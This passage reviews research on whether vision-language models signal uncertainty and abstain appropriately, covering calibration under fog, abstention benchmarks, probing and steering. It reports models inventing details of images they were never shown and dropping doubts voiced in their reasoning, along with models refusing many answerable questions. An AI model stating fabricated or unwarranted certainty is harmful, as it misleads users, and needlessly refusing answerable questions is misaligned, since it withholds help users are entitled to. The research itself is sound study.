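| Qwen3-VL-2B, fog, 62.5 m | 97% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, severe motion blur | 93% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, severe glare | 87% | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fog, 15.6 m | 74% | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fog, 1.95 m | 25% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, severe low light | 22% | 0.62 |

Answer probability is good at separating right answers from wrong ones while the image still contains usable detail, and no signal could do this for pure guesses. But the average probability stays at 81% in the thickest fog, when it should drop to about 25%.

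A cut-off set on clear images can let through many wrong answers when visibility is poor. In fog or water with visibility of 15.6 metres or less, Qwen3-VL-2B's answers with a probability of at least 90% were right only 45% of the time. On clean photographs, nearly all its answers had a probability that high, and 99% were right. The model seems to treat poor evidence as if it were good, as people did when researchers disrupted their visual cortex with magnetic pulses. The comparison is rough, because the probabilities above 90% may have been lower in fog than on clean photographs.

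The compressed 7-billion-parameter model in the Ferdous companion study avoided this mistake. A cut-off that accepted 90% of its answers on clean photographs accepted only 39% in severe low light, and all of those were right. The compressed small model was less safe. Under severe glare, its cut-off accepted 65% of its answers, and 18% of those were wrong.

The studies also calculate the probability differently, which can greatly affect the result. Fauzan and Surya take the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other options, while Ferdous averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a written answer. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average probability of 99.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 everyday visual questions, of which it got 55.6% right. The paper suggests that this is partly due to how it combined token probabilities over short answers.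 But in the contrast experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the gap between the same model's two answer scores predicted its errors well.

Confident errors on damaged images are common in other models too. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. They measured the gap between confidence and correctness, which is 1 − p for a right answer with probability p, and p for a wrong one. When damage turned a right answer into a wrong one, this gap grew by 0.68 on average. The gap on the clean image can't be below 0, so the new wrong answers had an average probability of at least 68%. The researchers chose questions whose answers changed easily when the image got worse, so such errors would probably be rarer in ordinary use.

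### Too little fog to notice

ImageNet-C, a widely used set of damaged images, grades fog from 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya estimated the visibility for these grades by finding the distance that leaves the same contrast. Grade 1 corresponded to about 110 metres and grade 5 to about 55. In their own sweep of visibilities, accuracy began to collapse only at much lower values.

At grade 5, Qwen3-VL-2B was still right 97% of the time. A model that is 95% confident looks well calibrated at that grade, and testing only the five grades would not reveal that it stays almost as confident when it can see nothing. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy varied by 2.2 points across the five grades, compared with 55.4 points in the full sweep.

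The conversion to metres is approximate. The researchers' original method failed because it estimated clearer air for grade 5 than for grade 1, and they replaced it after seeing the results. The same grade also corresponded to very different visibilities in different photographs. But the small loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the conversion.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scans and other medical images with 18 kinds of damage. It reports that overconfidence grows as images get worse. However, radiologists removed any image too damaged to show the features needed for the answer, and average accuracy fell by only about 3 points. Removing those images makes the test realistic for a clinic, but it also means the test can't show what the models do when the evidence is gone.

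Liu and colleagues also measured confidence by how consistently a model repeats its answer, without asking it for a number. Ten identical answers score 1. With four options, a model that gives one answer seven times and another three times scores about 0.56 rather than 0.7. The score isn't a probability of being right, so the gap between it and accuracy isn't calibration error in the usual sense.

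### Larger and commercial models

*Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) is the earliest comparable test of commercial models. It covered GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, using noise, blur and JPEG compression at five strengths. The models' stated confidence stayed fairly steady as accuracy fell. In one example, GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, then with more noise said there was nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence.

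The models sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers left those cases out of both averages. GPT-4V refused most often on the hard questions and had the lowest calibration error. It may have avoided some of its worst guesses by refusing. The sets were small, with 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks. All three models are now several generations old.

The later Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern in its answer probability. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. This benchmark corrupts whole channels of a model's input instead of gradually degrading one image. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, six of the eight with available probabilities stayed at or near 100% confidence at every level of damage.

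The closest test of current commercial models is Vohra and Xu's eye exam from November 2026. They had models read printed codes of five random characters at ten sizes, report whether they could read each code, and give a confidence from 0 to 100. When the text was less than half the size a model could usually read, no model got a single code right. Five of the seven models claimed to read the code, or gave a confidence of 70 or more, in at most 14% of these cases.

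The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 98% of cases, but every time the model was confident in its answer that the code was *unreadable*. A researcher who recorded only the confidence number would have wrongly concluded that both models were extremely overconfident.

These results are much better than those of the small models in fog, but the task was also different. A model can make a plausible guess at a multiple-choice question but not at a random code. Vohra and Xu think this largely explains why Gemini rarely claimed to read tiny codes but often gave confident wrong answers about small objects in photographs.

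Claude's replies about the photographs were informative enough to act on. Vohra and Xu calculated the effect of sending Claude enlarged sections of a photograph only after it said it couldn't tell or gave a confidence below 70. Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy would rise from 72.4% to 82.9%, close to the 83.5% it reached when it always received the sections.

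## Does stated confidence pick out wrong answers to ordinary visual questions?

Dyn-VQA, a set of questions about pictures, includes an image of Mars with the question of how many humans have landed on "this planet". A model can get this wrong because it doesn't recognise Mars, or because it recognises Mars but doesn't know the answer. Most benchmark questions mix perception, knowledge and reasoning like this. If a model's confidence fails to pick out its errors, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model misjudges what it sees or what it knows.

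A good score is ambiguous too, because a model can earn one just by noticing which questions look hard.

### Models that reason with images

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, compared three groups of models: ordinary instruction-following models, models that reason at length in text, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, that also work with the image while they reason. The tasks covered academic questions about images, questions about videos, factual questions and maths. These are some of the results on MMMU-Pro, which has questions from many academic subjects with ten options each:

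| Model | Group | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasons with images | 74% | 5 | 0.80 |
| o4-mini | Reasons with images | 69% | 17 | 0.79 |
| o1 | Reasons in text | 70% | 25 | 0.70 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | Reasons in text | 55% | 31 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-following | 65% | 32 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-following | 54% | 39 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Instruction-following | 39% | 50 | 0.59 |

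o3 was only about 3 points more accurate than o1, but its calibration error was a fifth as large and its confidence separated right from wrong answers much better, so accuracy doesn't explain its lead. Xuan and colleagues attribute the lead to reasoning with images. They may be right, but OpenAI made both models in the group and hasn't published how it trained them, so some other difference in training could be responsible.

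They also tested GPT-5, which had an AUROC of 0.82 and a calibration error of 11 points. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the scores are not a guide to its current ones.

On MathVista, a set of maths questions with pictures, o3 had the lowest calibration error of 15 models but an AUROC of only 0.59. These results may reflect faulty marking, so they aren't good evidence that o3 is well calibrated but can't spot its own errors in maths. All 15 models scored between 40% and 52% on MathVista, but between 18% and 66% on another set of visual maths questions, where o3's AUROC was 0.82. Faulty marking could explain why such different models scored so similarly on MathVista, and it would push every AUROC towards 0.5.

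### The same problem as a picture and as text

IsoBench covers four subjects and presents each problem both as a picture and as text, which helps separate perception from reasoning. It also shows how much a mixture of easy and hard questions can make a model look better than it is.

When o3 received the problems as text, its AUROC was 0.93 over all subjects but lower within each subject: 0.39 in mathematics, 0.76 in science, 0.86 in games and 0.88 in algorithms. The mathematics figure means little because it rests on very few errors. The model got 99% of the mathematics right but only 63% of the games, which were chess problems, so being less confident about chess than about algebra would catch many of its errors without any checking of individual answers. MMMU-Pro also spans many subjects, so the same effect could partly explain the AUROCs of about 0.8 there.

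The mathematics problems are a good test of whether models notice their visual errors. They ask, for example, whether a function is even or odd, or whether it is convex or concave, and the model sees either the formula or a plot. Nearly every answer was right when the strongest models had the formula. Their errors on the plots must therefore come mostly from handling the picture:

| Model | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with plots | AUROC with plots |
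|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% | 93% | 0.69 |
| o3 | 99% | 90% | 0.55 |
| o4-mini | 99% | 86% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 84% | 0.61 |
| o1 | 99% | 76% | 0.51 |
| InternVL3 78B | 99% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 99% | 60% | 0.46 |

Stated confidence was almost useless for picking out wrong answers in most of these models, including the two that reason with images. Poor monitoring of abstract reasoning probably doesn't explain this, because the same models could solve the problems in text. Visible differences in difficulty could explain a low score only if a model was more confident on the harder kinds of question, which could have happened here because the subject mixes several kinds. The method also differs between text and images, since a model can test a formula with algebra but has to compare the two halves of a plot. Still, this is the study's best evidence that models failed to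 notice their own visual errors.

Asking for confidence in a separate step after the answer raised o3's AUROC on the plots from 0.55 to 0.70 and o4-mini's from 0.50 to 0.60.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what stated confidence depends on in Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer open model. They had it answer visual maths questions by writing a description of the image, some reasoning and an answer. They then replaced one part with a different version and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. The model's confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases when they replaced the description, compared with about 20% when they replaced the reasoning. This suggests that its confidence depended less on its description of the image than on its reasoning. But the model still had the image itself, and two different descriptions can both be accurate, so some of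 the unchanged ratings may have been reasonable.

### Asking about the picture first

Xuan and colleagues propose a two-stage prompt to improve calibration. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description. It then answers the question and gives a final confidence, taking the description and the first rating into account.

On the IsoBench pictures, the two-stage prompt cut Qwen2.5-VL 72B's calibration error from 43 points to 37, and InternVL3 78B's from 41 to 33. These gains are modest and come partly from better answers. Qwen2.5-VL 72B's accuracy rose by 3 points, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy even if its confidence stays the same. Its average confidence seems to have fallen only from about 97% to 94%. For o4-mini, simply asking for confidence after the answer worked slightly better than the two-stage prompt.

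When Qwen2.5-VL 7B was given human-written descriptions of the pictures, its accuracy rose from 48% to 66% and its calibration error fell from 47 points to 30. Much of its trouble was therefore in reading the pictures, but it remained far too confident even with the right descriptions.

### When "unsure" is the safe answer

In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) compared stated confidence with answer probability and with agreement between repeated answers. To measure agreement, they sampled ten more answers to each question and counted how many matched the original. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DeepSeek-VL2-16B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on Dyn-VQA, MMMU-Pro and Visual7W, which has simpler questions about photographs.

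They turned each signal into a verdict of "certain" or "uncertain" and measured alignment, the share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. The trouble with alignment is that it rewards a weak model for doubting everything. LLaVA demonstrated this by accident: when the researchers told it "I don't think your answer is right", it rejected all its answers. Here is its alignment:

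| LLaVA-1.5 | Dyn-VQA | Visual7W | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 53% | 41% | 25% |
| Answer probability | 85% | 71% | 68% |
| Agreement between answers | 90% | 71% | 67% |
| Rejecting every answer | 90% | 58% | 68% |

Answer probability and agreement clearly helped tell right answers from wrong ones only on Visual7W. On Dyn-VQA and MMMU-Pro, neither did noticeably better than rejecting every answer, though both look far better than stated confidence on all three sets. They also had an advantage over stated confidence, because the researchers chose their cut-offs using separate questions with known answers, while the model set its own standard for saying "certain".

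The same problem affects the comparison between VLMs and the text-only language models behind them. Dyn-VQA has a text version of each question, such as one that names Mars instead of showing it. Ding and colleagues found that the VLMs were less accurate on the picture version than the language models were on the text, but had higher alignment, and suggest that VLMs are aware of their limits in combining images with text. Their figures also allow us to work out the type-2 rates:

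| Model | Alignment | Right answers called "certain" | Wrong answers called "certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (text) | 73% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 76% | 45% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-MoE (text) | 34% | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 65% | 3% | 24% |
| Vicuna-1.5 (text) | 15% | 99% | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53% | 75% | 49% |

DeepSeek-VL2's alignment nearly doubled, but the model was far more likely to call an answer certain when the answer was wrong. It scored well on alignment because it was usually wrong and usually unsure. Qwen's rates hardly changed. Only LLaVA got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so the self-awareness explanation fits one of the three models.

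### Two confidences for one answer

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared answer probability with stated confidence in seven models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In some of the paper's examples, a model gives the right answer a probability of about 90% but states a confidence below 60%. In others, it states 100% confidence in a wrong answer but gives that answer a lower probability.

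The AUROCs show how much this matters across a whole benchmark. MMBench tests general visual understanding, and MMStar has harder questions that require the picture:

| Model and benchmark | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, MMBench | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMBench | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
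| MiniCPM-V-2.6, MMStar | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMStar | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Stated confidence and answer probability are measured on the same questions, so question difficulty and the mix of perception and reasoning can't by themselves explain the gap. Stated confidence leaves out information that the model's output layer contains. Some of that information may only reflect how hard a question looks, and part of the gap may arise because stated confidence takes fewer values. The gap was reversed for InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 and answer probability was at chance.

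The combined score weighs the two confidences, how closely they agree, and how clearly the top option leads the others. Dang and colleagues fit the weights on questions with known answers, then shift the scores so that their average matches the model's accuracy. On MMStar, GPT-4o's calibration error was 8 points with the combined score, compared with 22 for the better of the two confidences alone. But the combined score was slightly worse than answer probability alone at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, as measured by AUROC.

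### Why rescaling can't find the errors

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on questions about X-rays and other medical images. The models came from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families and had 2 to 38 billion parameters. All were overconfident, including the largest. From the smallest Qwen3-VL to the largest, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, but average confidence, measured by agreement between repeated answers, also rose, from 86% to 95%.

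The researchers then corrected the confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × old confidence + b))

Fitting sets a and b so that the new numbers match the rate of right answers. For the confidence stated by the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced the average calibration error from 24 points to 4 on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, and from 42 to 4 on open ones. The AUROC did not change, and for Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions it was 0.71 before and after.

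Four answers are enough to see why. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example rescales confidence by multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 20 points:

| Answer | Result | Stated | Rescaled | Rescaled, with an image check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 95% | 56% | 56% |
| B | Wrong | 90% | 52% | 40% |
| C | Right | 85% | 48% | 48% |
| D | Wrong | 80% | 44% | 44% |

Half the answers are right, but the average stated confidence is 87.5%, a gap of 37.5 points. Rescaling lowers the average confidence to 50%, which removes the gap.

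To compute the AUROC, we compare each right answer with each wrong one. A has more confidence than B and D, and C has more than D but less than B. The right answer has more confidence in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Rescaling with any strictly increasing formula, such as Platt scaling with a positive a, keeps the answers in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged. A doctor with time to recheck only the two least confident answers would pick C and D before or after rescaling, and miss the error in B.

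Rescaling is still worthwhile for someone who has to interpret a single number, provided the new images resemble those behind the formula.

Moving B below C requires new information about B. Byun and colleagues get it by sampling ten answers about the original image and ten about a slightly altered copy, then measuring how uncertain and unstable the answers are. In the last column of the example, this check lowers B to 40% and raises the AUROC to 1.

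Measuring how much an answer depends on the image can reveal high-confidence errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the fifth of answers least sensitive to the image. In most of the models, 25% to 30% of these answers on HallusionBench, a test of visual hallucinations, were both wrong and above the median in answer probability.

In the medical study, adding the image check raised the AUROC of stated confidence on open questions by an average of 10 points across the eight models. InternVL3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.74. On closed questions, the gains were small and inconsistent, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B's AUROC fell slightly. The check needs 20 extra answers per question.

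## Do models hold back when the evidence is missing?

If a video stops before a race ends, it doesn't show who won, so a model asked to name the winner should decline. Abstention needs separate tests because a model's confidence does not always predict whether it will decline. Qwen3-VL-2B stayed confident in thick fog but usually declined when it had a suitable option. On the contrast task, Qwen2.5-VL withheld hundreds of right answers even though its answer probability was informative.

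Such a test also needs answerable questions, to catch false abstentions, in which a model declines a question that the evidence does answer.

### Known unknowns

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *MM-SAP*, built an early benchmark of whether models know what they can perceive. It sorts questions into "known knowns", which the model answers correctly, and "known unknowns", which it rightly refuses. Its 1,150 multiple-choice questions all include an option to refuse:

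- 400 ask about basic features such as colour, which every model should be able to see.
- 350 require knowledge, such as recognising a landmark. If a model refused one of these, the researchers asked again without the refusal option, and the refusal counted as correct only if the model then chose a wrong answer.
- 400 ask for information that isn't in the picture.

OpenAI's GPT-4V refused 77% of the questions about things outside the picture, while the open models, with 6 to 17 billion parameters, refused 19% to 38%. Qwen-VL-Max, a commercial model, refused 70% of these questions but only 2% of the basic ones, so it wasn't refusing indiscriminately.

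The benchmark's overall score adds the share of questions answered correctly to the share rightly refused, so a weak model can score higher by refusing every question. LLaVA-7B scored 44.5 out of 100. If it had refused every question, it would have scored about 51, with credit for all 400 questions about things outside the picture and roughly half of the knowledge questions.

### One change to a scene

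Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, use a score that gives no credit for refusing everything. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, contains 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics scenes. One item in each pair is answerable, and a single change makes the other unanswerable:

| Change | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A wall hides the outcome | 202 | Which of two balls leaves the tunnel first? |
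| The video stops before a chaotic outcome | 500 | Which colour does the tumbling die land on? |
| Same video as the clear version of a wall scene, different question | 202 | Asks for a detail that the video can't reveal |
| Same video as the complete version of a chaotic scene, different question | 500 | "What is the weight of the red color?" |

Three AI judges read each reply without seeing the video and voted on whether it was an abstention. A reply such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to go left" counted as an answer.

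Pramono and colleagues call their measure the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, although it uses no confidence ratings and doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense:

score = accuracy on answerable items × (abstention on unanswerable items − abstention on answerable items)

A negative difference counts as 0. A model that always declines or never declines scores 0. A perfect score is 1.

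Here is how Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash earned its score when the prompt didn't mention abstaining:

| Set | Accuracy | Abstention, unanswerable | Abstention, answerable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 73.9% | 44.1% | 2.6% | 0.306 |
| Wall scenes, flawed question | 76.6% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 0.293 |
| Video stops early | 53.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 0.222 |
| Chaotic scenes, flawed question | 49.7% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.347 |

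For the wall scenes, the score is 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026), or about 0.31. The published score of 0.292 is the average of the four scores. Applying the formula to the model's average accuracy and abstention rates would give about 0.30 instead.

That score of 0.292 was the best among 16 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3-VL, Gemma and LLaVA families. GPT-5 Pro was more accurate, at 72%, but abstained on only 18% of the unanswerable items and scored 0.126.

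The prompt may have lowered these scores. It told the model that it was part of a robot, that "accuracy and efficiency are both critical", and that it should finish with an answer. Casual questions about a video would put less pressure on the model to give a definite answer.

### Inviting "I don't know"

A second prompt added an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing if the evidence was insufficient. The best score rose to 0.568. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved it with a low reasoning budget, up from 0.197 without the instruction. The model's abstention rate on unanswerable items rose from 30% to 86%, and its accuracy hardly changed.

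Pramono and colleagues conclude that models detect when evidence is missing but don't report it. Alternatively, inviting a model to decline may lower its threshold for declining any question, whether or not evidence is missing.

False abstentions help to decide between them. If we count an abstention on an unanswerable scene as a hit and one on an answerable scene as a false alarm, a pure shift in criterion would leave d' unchanged. These are the rates for the wall scenes, without and with the invitation, and the values of d' that follow from them:

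| Model | Abstention, outcome hidden | Abstention, outcome visible | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 21.9% → 88.9% | 3.5% → 7.4% | 1.0 → 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 10.7% → 82.7% | 1.3% → 3.0% | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% → 75.7% | 2.6% → 6.9% | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7% → 58.4% | 4.3% → 35.8% | 0.5 → 0.6 |

The results for Gemma, a small open model, fit the criterion explanation almost exactly. It declined many more unanswerable questions, but it also declined many more answerable ones.

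A shift in criterion alone doesn't explain the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. If the invitation had only moved Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion far enough for it to decline 88.9% of the scenes without a visible outcome, the model should also have declined about 57% of the scenes with one. It declined 7.4%. The calculation assumes equally wide bell curves for the two kinds of scene, but the widths would have to differ greatly to explain a difference that large.

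A rise in d' doesn't prove that the model had already recognised the missing evidence without reporting it. The invitation to say "I don't know" may prompt a check that the model would otherwise skip. Similarly, a person asked "Who won?" may start describing the race, and consider whether they saw the finish only when told that "I don't know" is acceptable.

A model could also do well with a crude check, declining whenever it sees a wall, because the wall is what makes these scenes unanswerable. Adding scenes in which a wall hides nothing needed to answer the question would show whether models do this.

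On ordinary photographs, abstaining more came at a higher price. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested models on questions chosen so that the wording alone wouldn't reveal which were answerable. They either asked the question directly or asked the model to judge whether the photograph could answer it:

| Models | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
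|---|---|---|
| 8 open models | 11% → 78% | 0% → 23% |
| 3 commercial models | 16% → 95% | 2% → 32% |

The commercial models' averages again imply a rise in d', from about 1.1 to 2.1, so sensitivity changed as well as the criterion. But a false-abstention rate of 32% would be a serious nuisance in use. If nine in ten questions were answerable, about three-quarters of the models' refusals would be mistakes.

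The same trade-off between models appears in harder scenes. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions, included scenes where one object hides another. It found that no model both declined more than 55% of the unanswerable questions and was justified in more than 55% of its refusals.

### Flawed questions and missing evidence

Models detect flaws in a question's wording about four times as readily as missing visual evidence, according to Pramono and colleagues. In one example, Qwen3-VL Instruct predicted the path of a ball even though the video stopped too early to show it. But when asked for the weight of the colour red, it replied that colours have no weight.

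The factor of four is a median over models, and it combines two different comparisons. A model can reject the question about red without looking at the video. Such questions appear in the chaotic scenes, where most of the models that take video noticed flawed questions 3 to 25 times as often as missing endings. The gap was much smaller in the wall scenes, where the flawed questions ask for details that the video can't reveal.

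These ratios also come from an earlier version of the benchmark. A later review of its 226 wall pairs discarded 24 and corrected 22. On the corrected wall scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained about equally often for hidden outcomes (36%) and flawed questions (35%), while Qwen3-VL Instruct still abstained much less often for hidden outcomes (14%) than for flawed questions (45%). Many models do show this difference, but the fourfold ratio can't be assumed to hold for other questions.

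Models also notice missing evidence more easily when something visibly blocks the view. In the earlier version, they abstained 41% of the time when two balls raced through a tunnel, but never when asked whether a block would slide off, presumably because a likely answer was easy to guess.

### Does reasoning help?

Step-by-step reasoning helped one model in TRAPSBench and hurt another. Without an invitation to abstain, the models declined these shares of the unanswerable items:

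| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 9% at medium effort, 10% at high |

False abstentions stayed below 2% in every case, so these differences reflect real gains and losses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) reports a similar problem with instructions to robots, where more reasoning effort led to fewer abstentions in the GPT-5.4 family. The paper suggests that longer deliberation helps a model construct a plausible plan for a task it should decline.

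Pramono and colleagues also examined about 100 unwarranted answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of these answers described something that wasn't in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave the exact time at which a hidden object hit a wall and bounced back.

For the three models with readable reasoning, 17% to 24% of the traces contained doubts that the final answer left out. Qwen3-VL had the most such doubts, yet reasoning made it abstain less. Pramono and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded committed answers without penalising speculation, but they didn't test this.

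### Reading and changing the hidden states

The argument that models fail to express what they detect is based partly on their hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes from the input. Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states whether an item was answerable.

A probe trained and tested on the same set perfectly separated unanswerable and answerable items starting at the first layer, but this proves little, because scenes with a wall look different from scenes without one. The researchers therefore trained the probe on one set and tested it on another. The best AUROC across different kinds of physics scene was 0.91.

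That result came from a probe trained on wall scenes and tested on questions with false premises. The answerable and unanswerable test items shared the same videos, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a wall, but it may have picked up a more general sign that something was odd. Other combinations ranged from 0.57 to 0.88. All these figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of 37 layers.

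The signal was nearly as strong when tested only on unanswerable items that the model had wrongly answered. Probes also worked on Gemma and LLaVA. On He and Chen's photographs, a similar signal in Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an AUROC of 0.90 when the model answered directly, even though models rarely abstained in this mode.

A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. To test for an influence on behaviour, Pramono and colleagues took the average difference between hidden states for unanswerable and answerable items. They then added this difference to one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B while it handled answerable items, and subtracted it on unanswerable ones. This technique is called steering:

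| Prompt | Abstention on answerable items, signal added | Abstention on unanswerable items, signal subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| No invitation to abstain | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Invitation to abstain | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |

The signal can therefore change abstention. Without the invitation, adding it had almost no effect, which Pramono and colleagues interpret as a gate between what the model represents and what it will output. The gate isn't a general feature of VLMs, because adding the signal without an invitation raised abstention from 3% to 17% in Gemma and from 13% to 50% in LLaVA.

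Steering doesn't show that a model uses the signal without intervention. Adding the signal made Qwen abstain on scenes where it could have answered, and a shift in its criterion for abstaining would have the same effect. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the signal could partly reflect a general tendency to hedge, and that they haven't traced how abstention arises naturally. Their best evidence that the model normally uses the signal is that subtracting it removed abstentions the model would otherwise have made.

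So the information is present and can affect the reply. This supports the view that poor perception isn't the whole problem, but it doesn't show that the models "know" they should abstain and merely fail to say so.

Steering may still be a useful remedy. *Dr. No* (2026) steered selected internal features of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6 and got better results than an abstention prompt on three sets of unsolvable visual questions.

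### When there is no image at all

The late-2025 models that Asadi and colleagues tested usually described an image even when none was sent, which should be the easiest case for holding back. The test consists of 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", sent without an image. GPT-5 judged the replies, and a reply passed if it mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty.

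The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, though neither was shown a tissue sample.

Models described absent images more often when the prompt included a common instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence. With that instruction, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Models did better in the companies' chat apps than when accessed directly, but that advantage disappeared when the message included a statement that it had one attachment.

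Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 benchmark questions without their images. Its accuracy was lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They infer that when the model proceeds as if it had an image, it uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. The change in instructions could also have affected its accuracy in other ways.

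Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. Models learn from questions paired with the right images, so nothing teaches them what to do with a missing or wrong one. Ignoring the image may also cost little during training. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher average loss (prediction error) than the best one that uses them by exactly

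I(answer; image | question)

This is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If most X-ray questions in the training data have answers that can be predicted from the question alone, the image adds little information, and training does little to teach the model to use it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten models with blank images, images from another field, and wrong images of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The models answered as if the evidence were valid in 45% to 88% of cases. Training them to decline such inputs cut this to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind. But in four training runs of one model, the trained model also wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images.

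### Newer models and partial evidence

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the GPT and Gemini models in these tests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, tested two newer ones in November, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on natural videos of everyday activities. These are their refusal rates:

| Condition | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question, plain prompt | 48% | 39% |
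| Same questions, no video supplied | 5% | 16% |
| Unanswerable question, prompt offering a guess or refusal | 78% | 86% |
| Answerable question, same offer | 0.3% | 0.5% |

With the offer, both models refused most unanswerable questions and almost no answerable ones, which is hard to explain as general caution. Without it, they answered more than half of the unanswerable questions, and removing the video made them refuse less often.

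Blank clips, by contrast, made the models refuse more often. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 73% of the time when the clip was blank, compared with 40% when a natural video lacked the answer. Gemini refused 43% and 27% of the time, respectively. Tests that blank out the input can therefore overstate how well a model detects ordinary gaps in the evidence.

In many cases, the evidence is only partly missing. In one video, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring, and the question is what work will follow. The finished floor makes one answer likely but not certain, so the best reply is a guess, stated as uncertain. With the plain prompt, none of the ten models tested gave an appropriate guess on more than 3.3% of such questions. Most stated the likely answer as fact.

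Having the option to guess helped GPT-6.1 Terra, which then guessed appropriately on 50% of these questions and refused to answer 20%. Gemini 3.8 Flash guessed appropriately on 24% and refused 35%. Qwen3-VL-8B guessed appropriately on 1.6% and refused 51%. Its refusals avoided false certainty but also withheld the clue that a guess would have given the user.

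## Do models know their own weaknesses or only what is hard for all?

Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will do worse on university exam questions than on naming colours. Nearly every model does worse on exam questions, so someone who had never seen this model's answers could have made the same prediction. The prediction therefore doesn't show that the model knows its own weaknesses.

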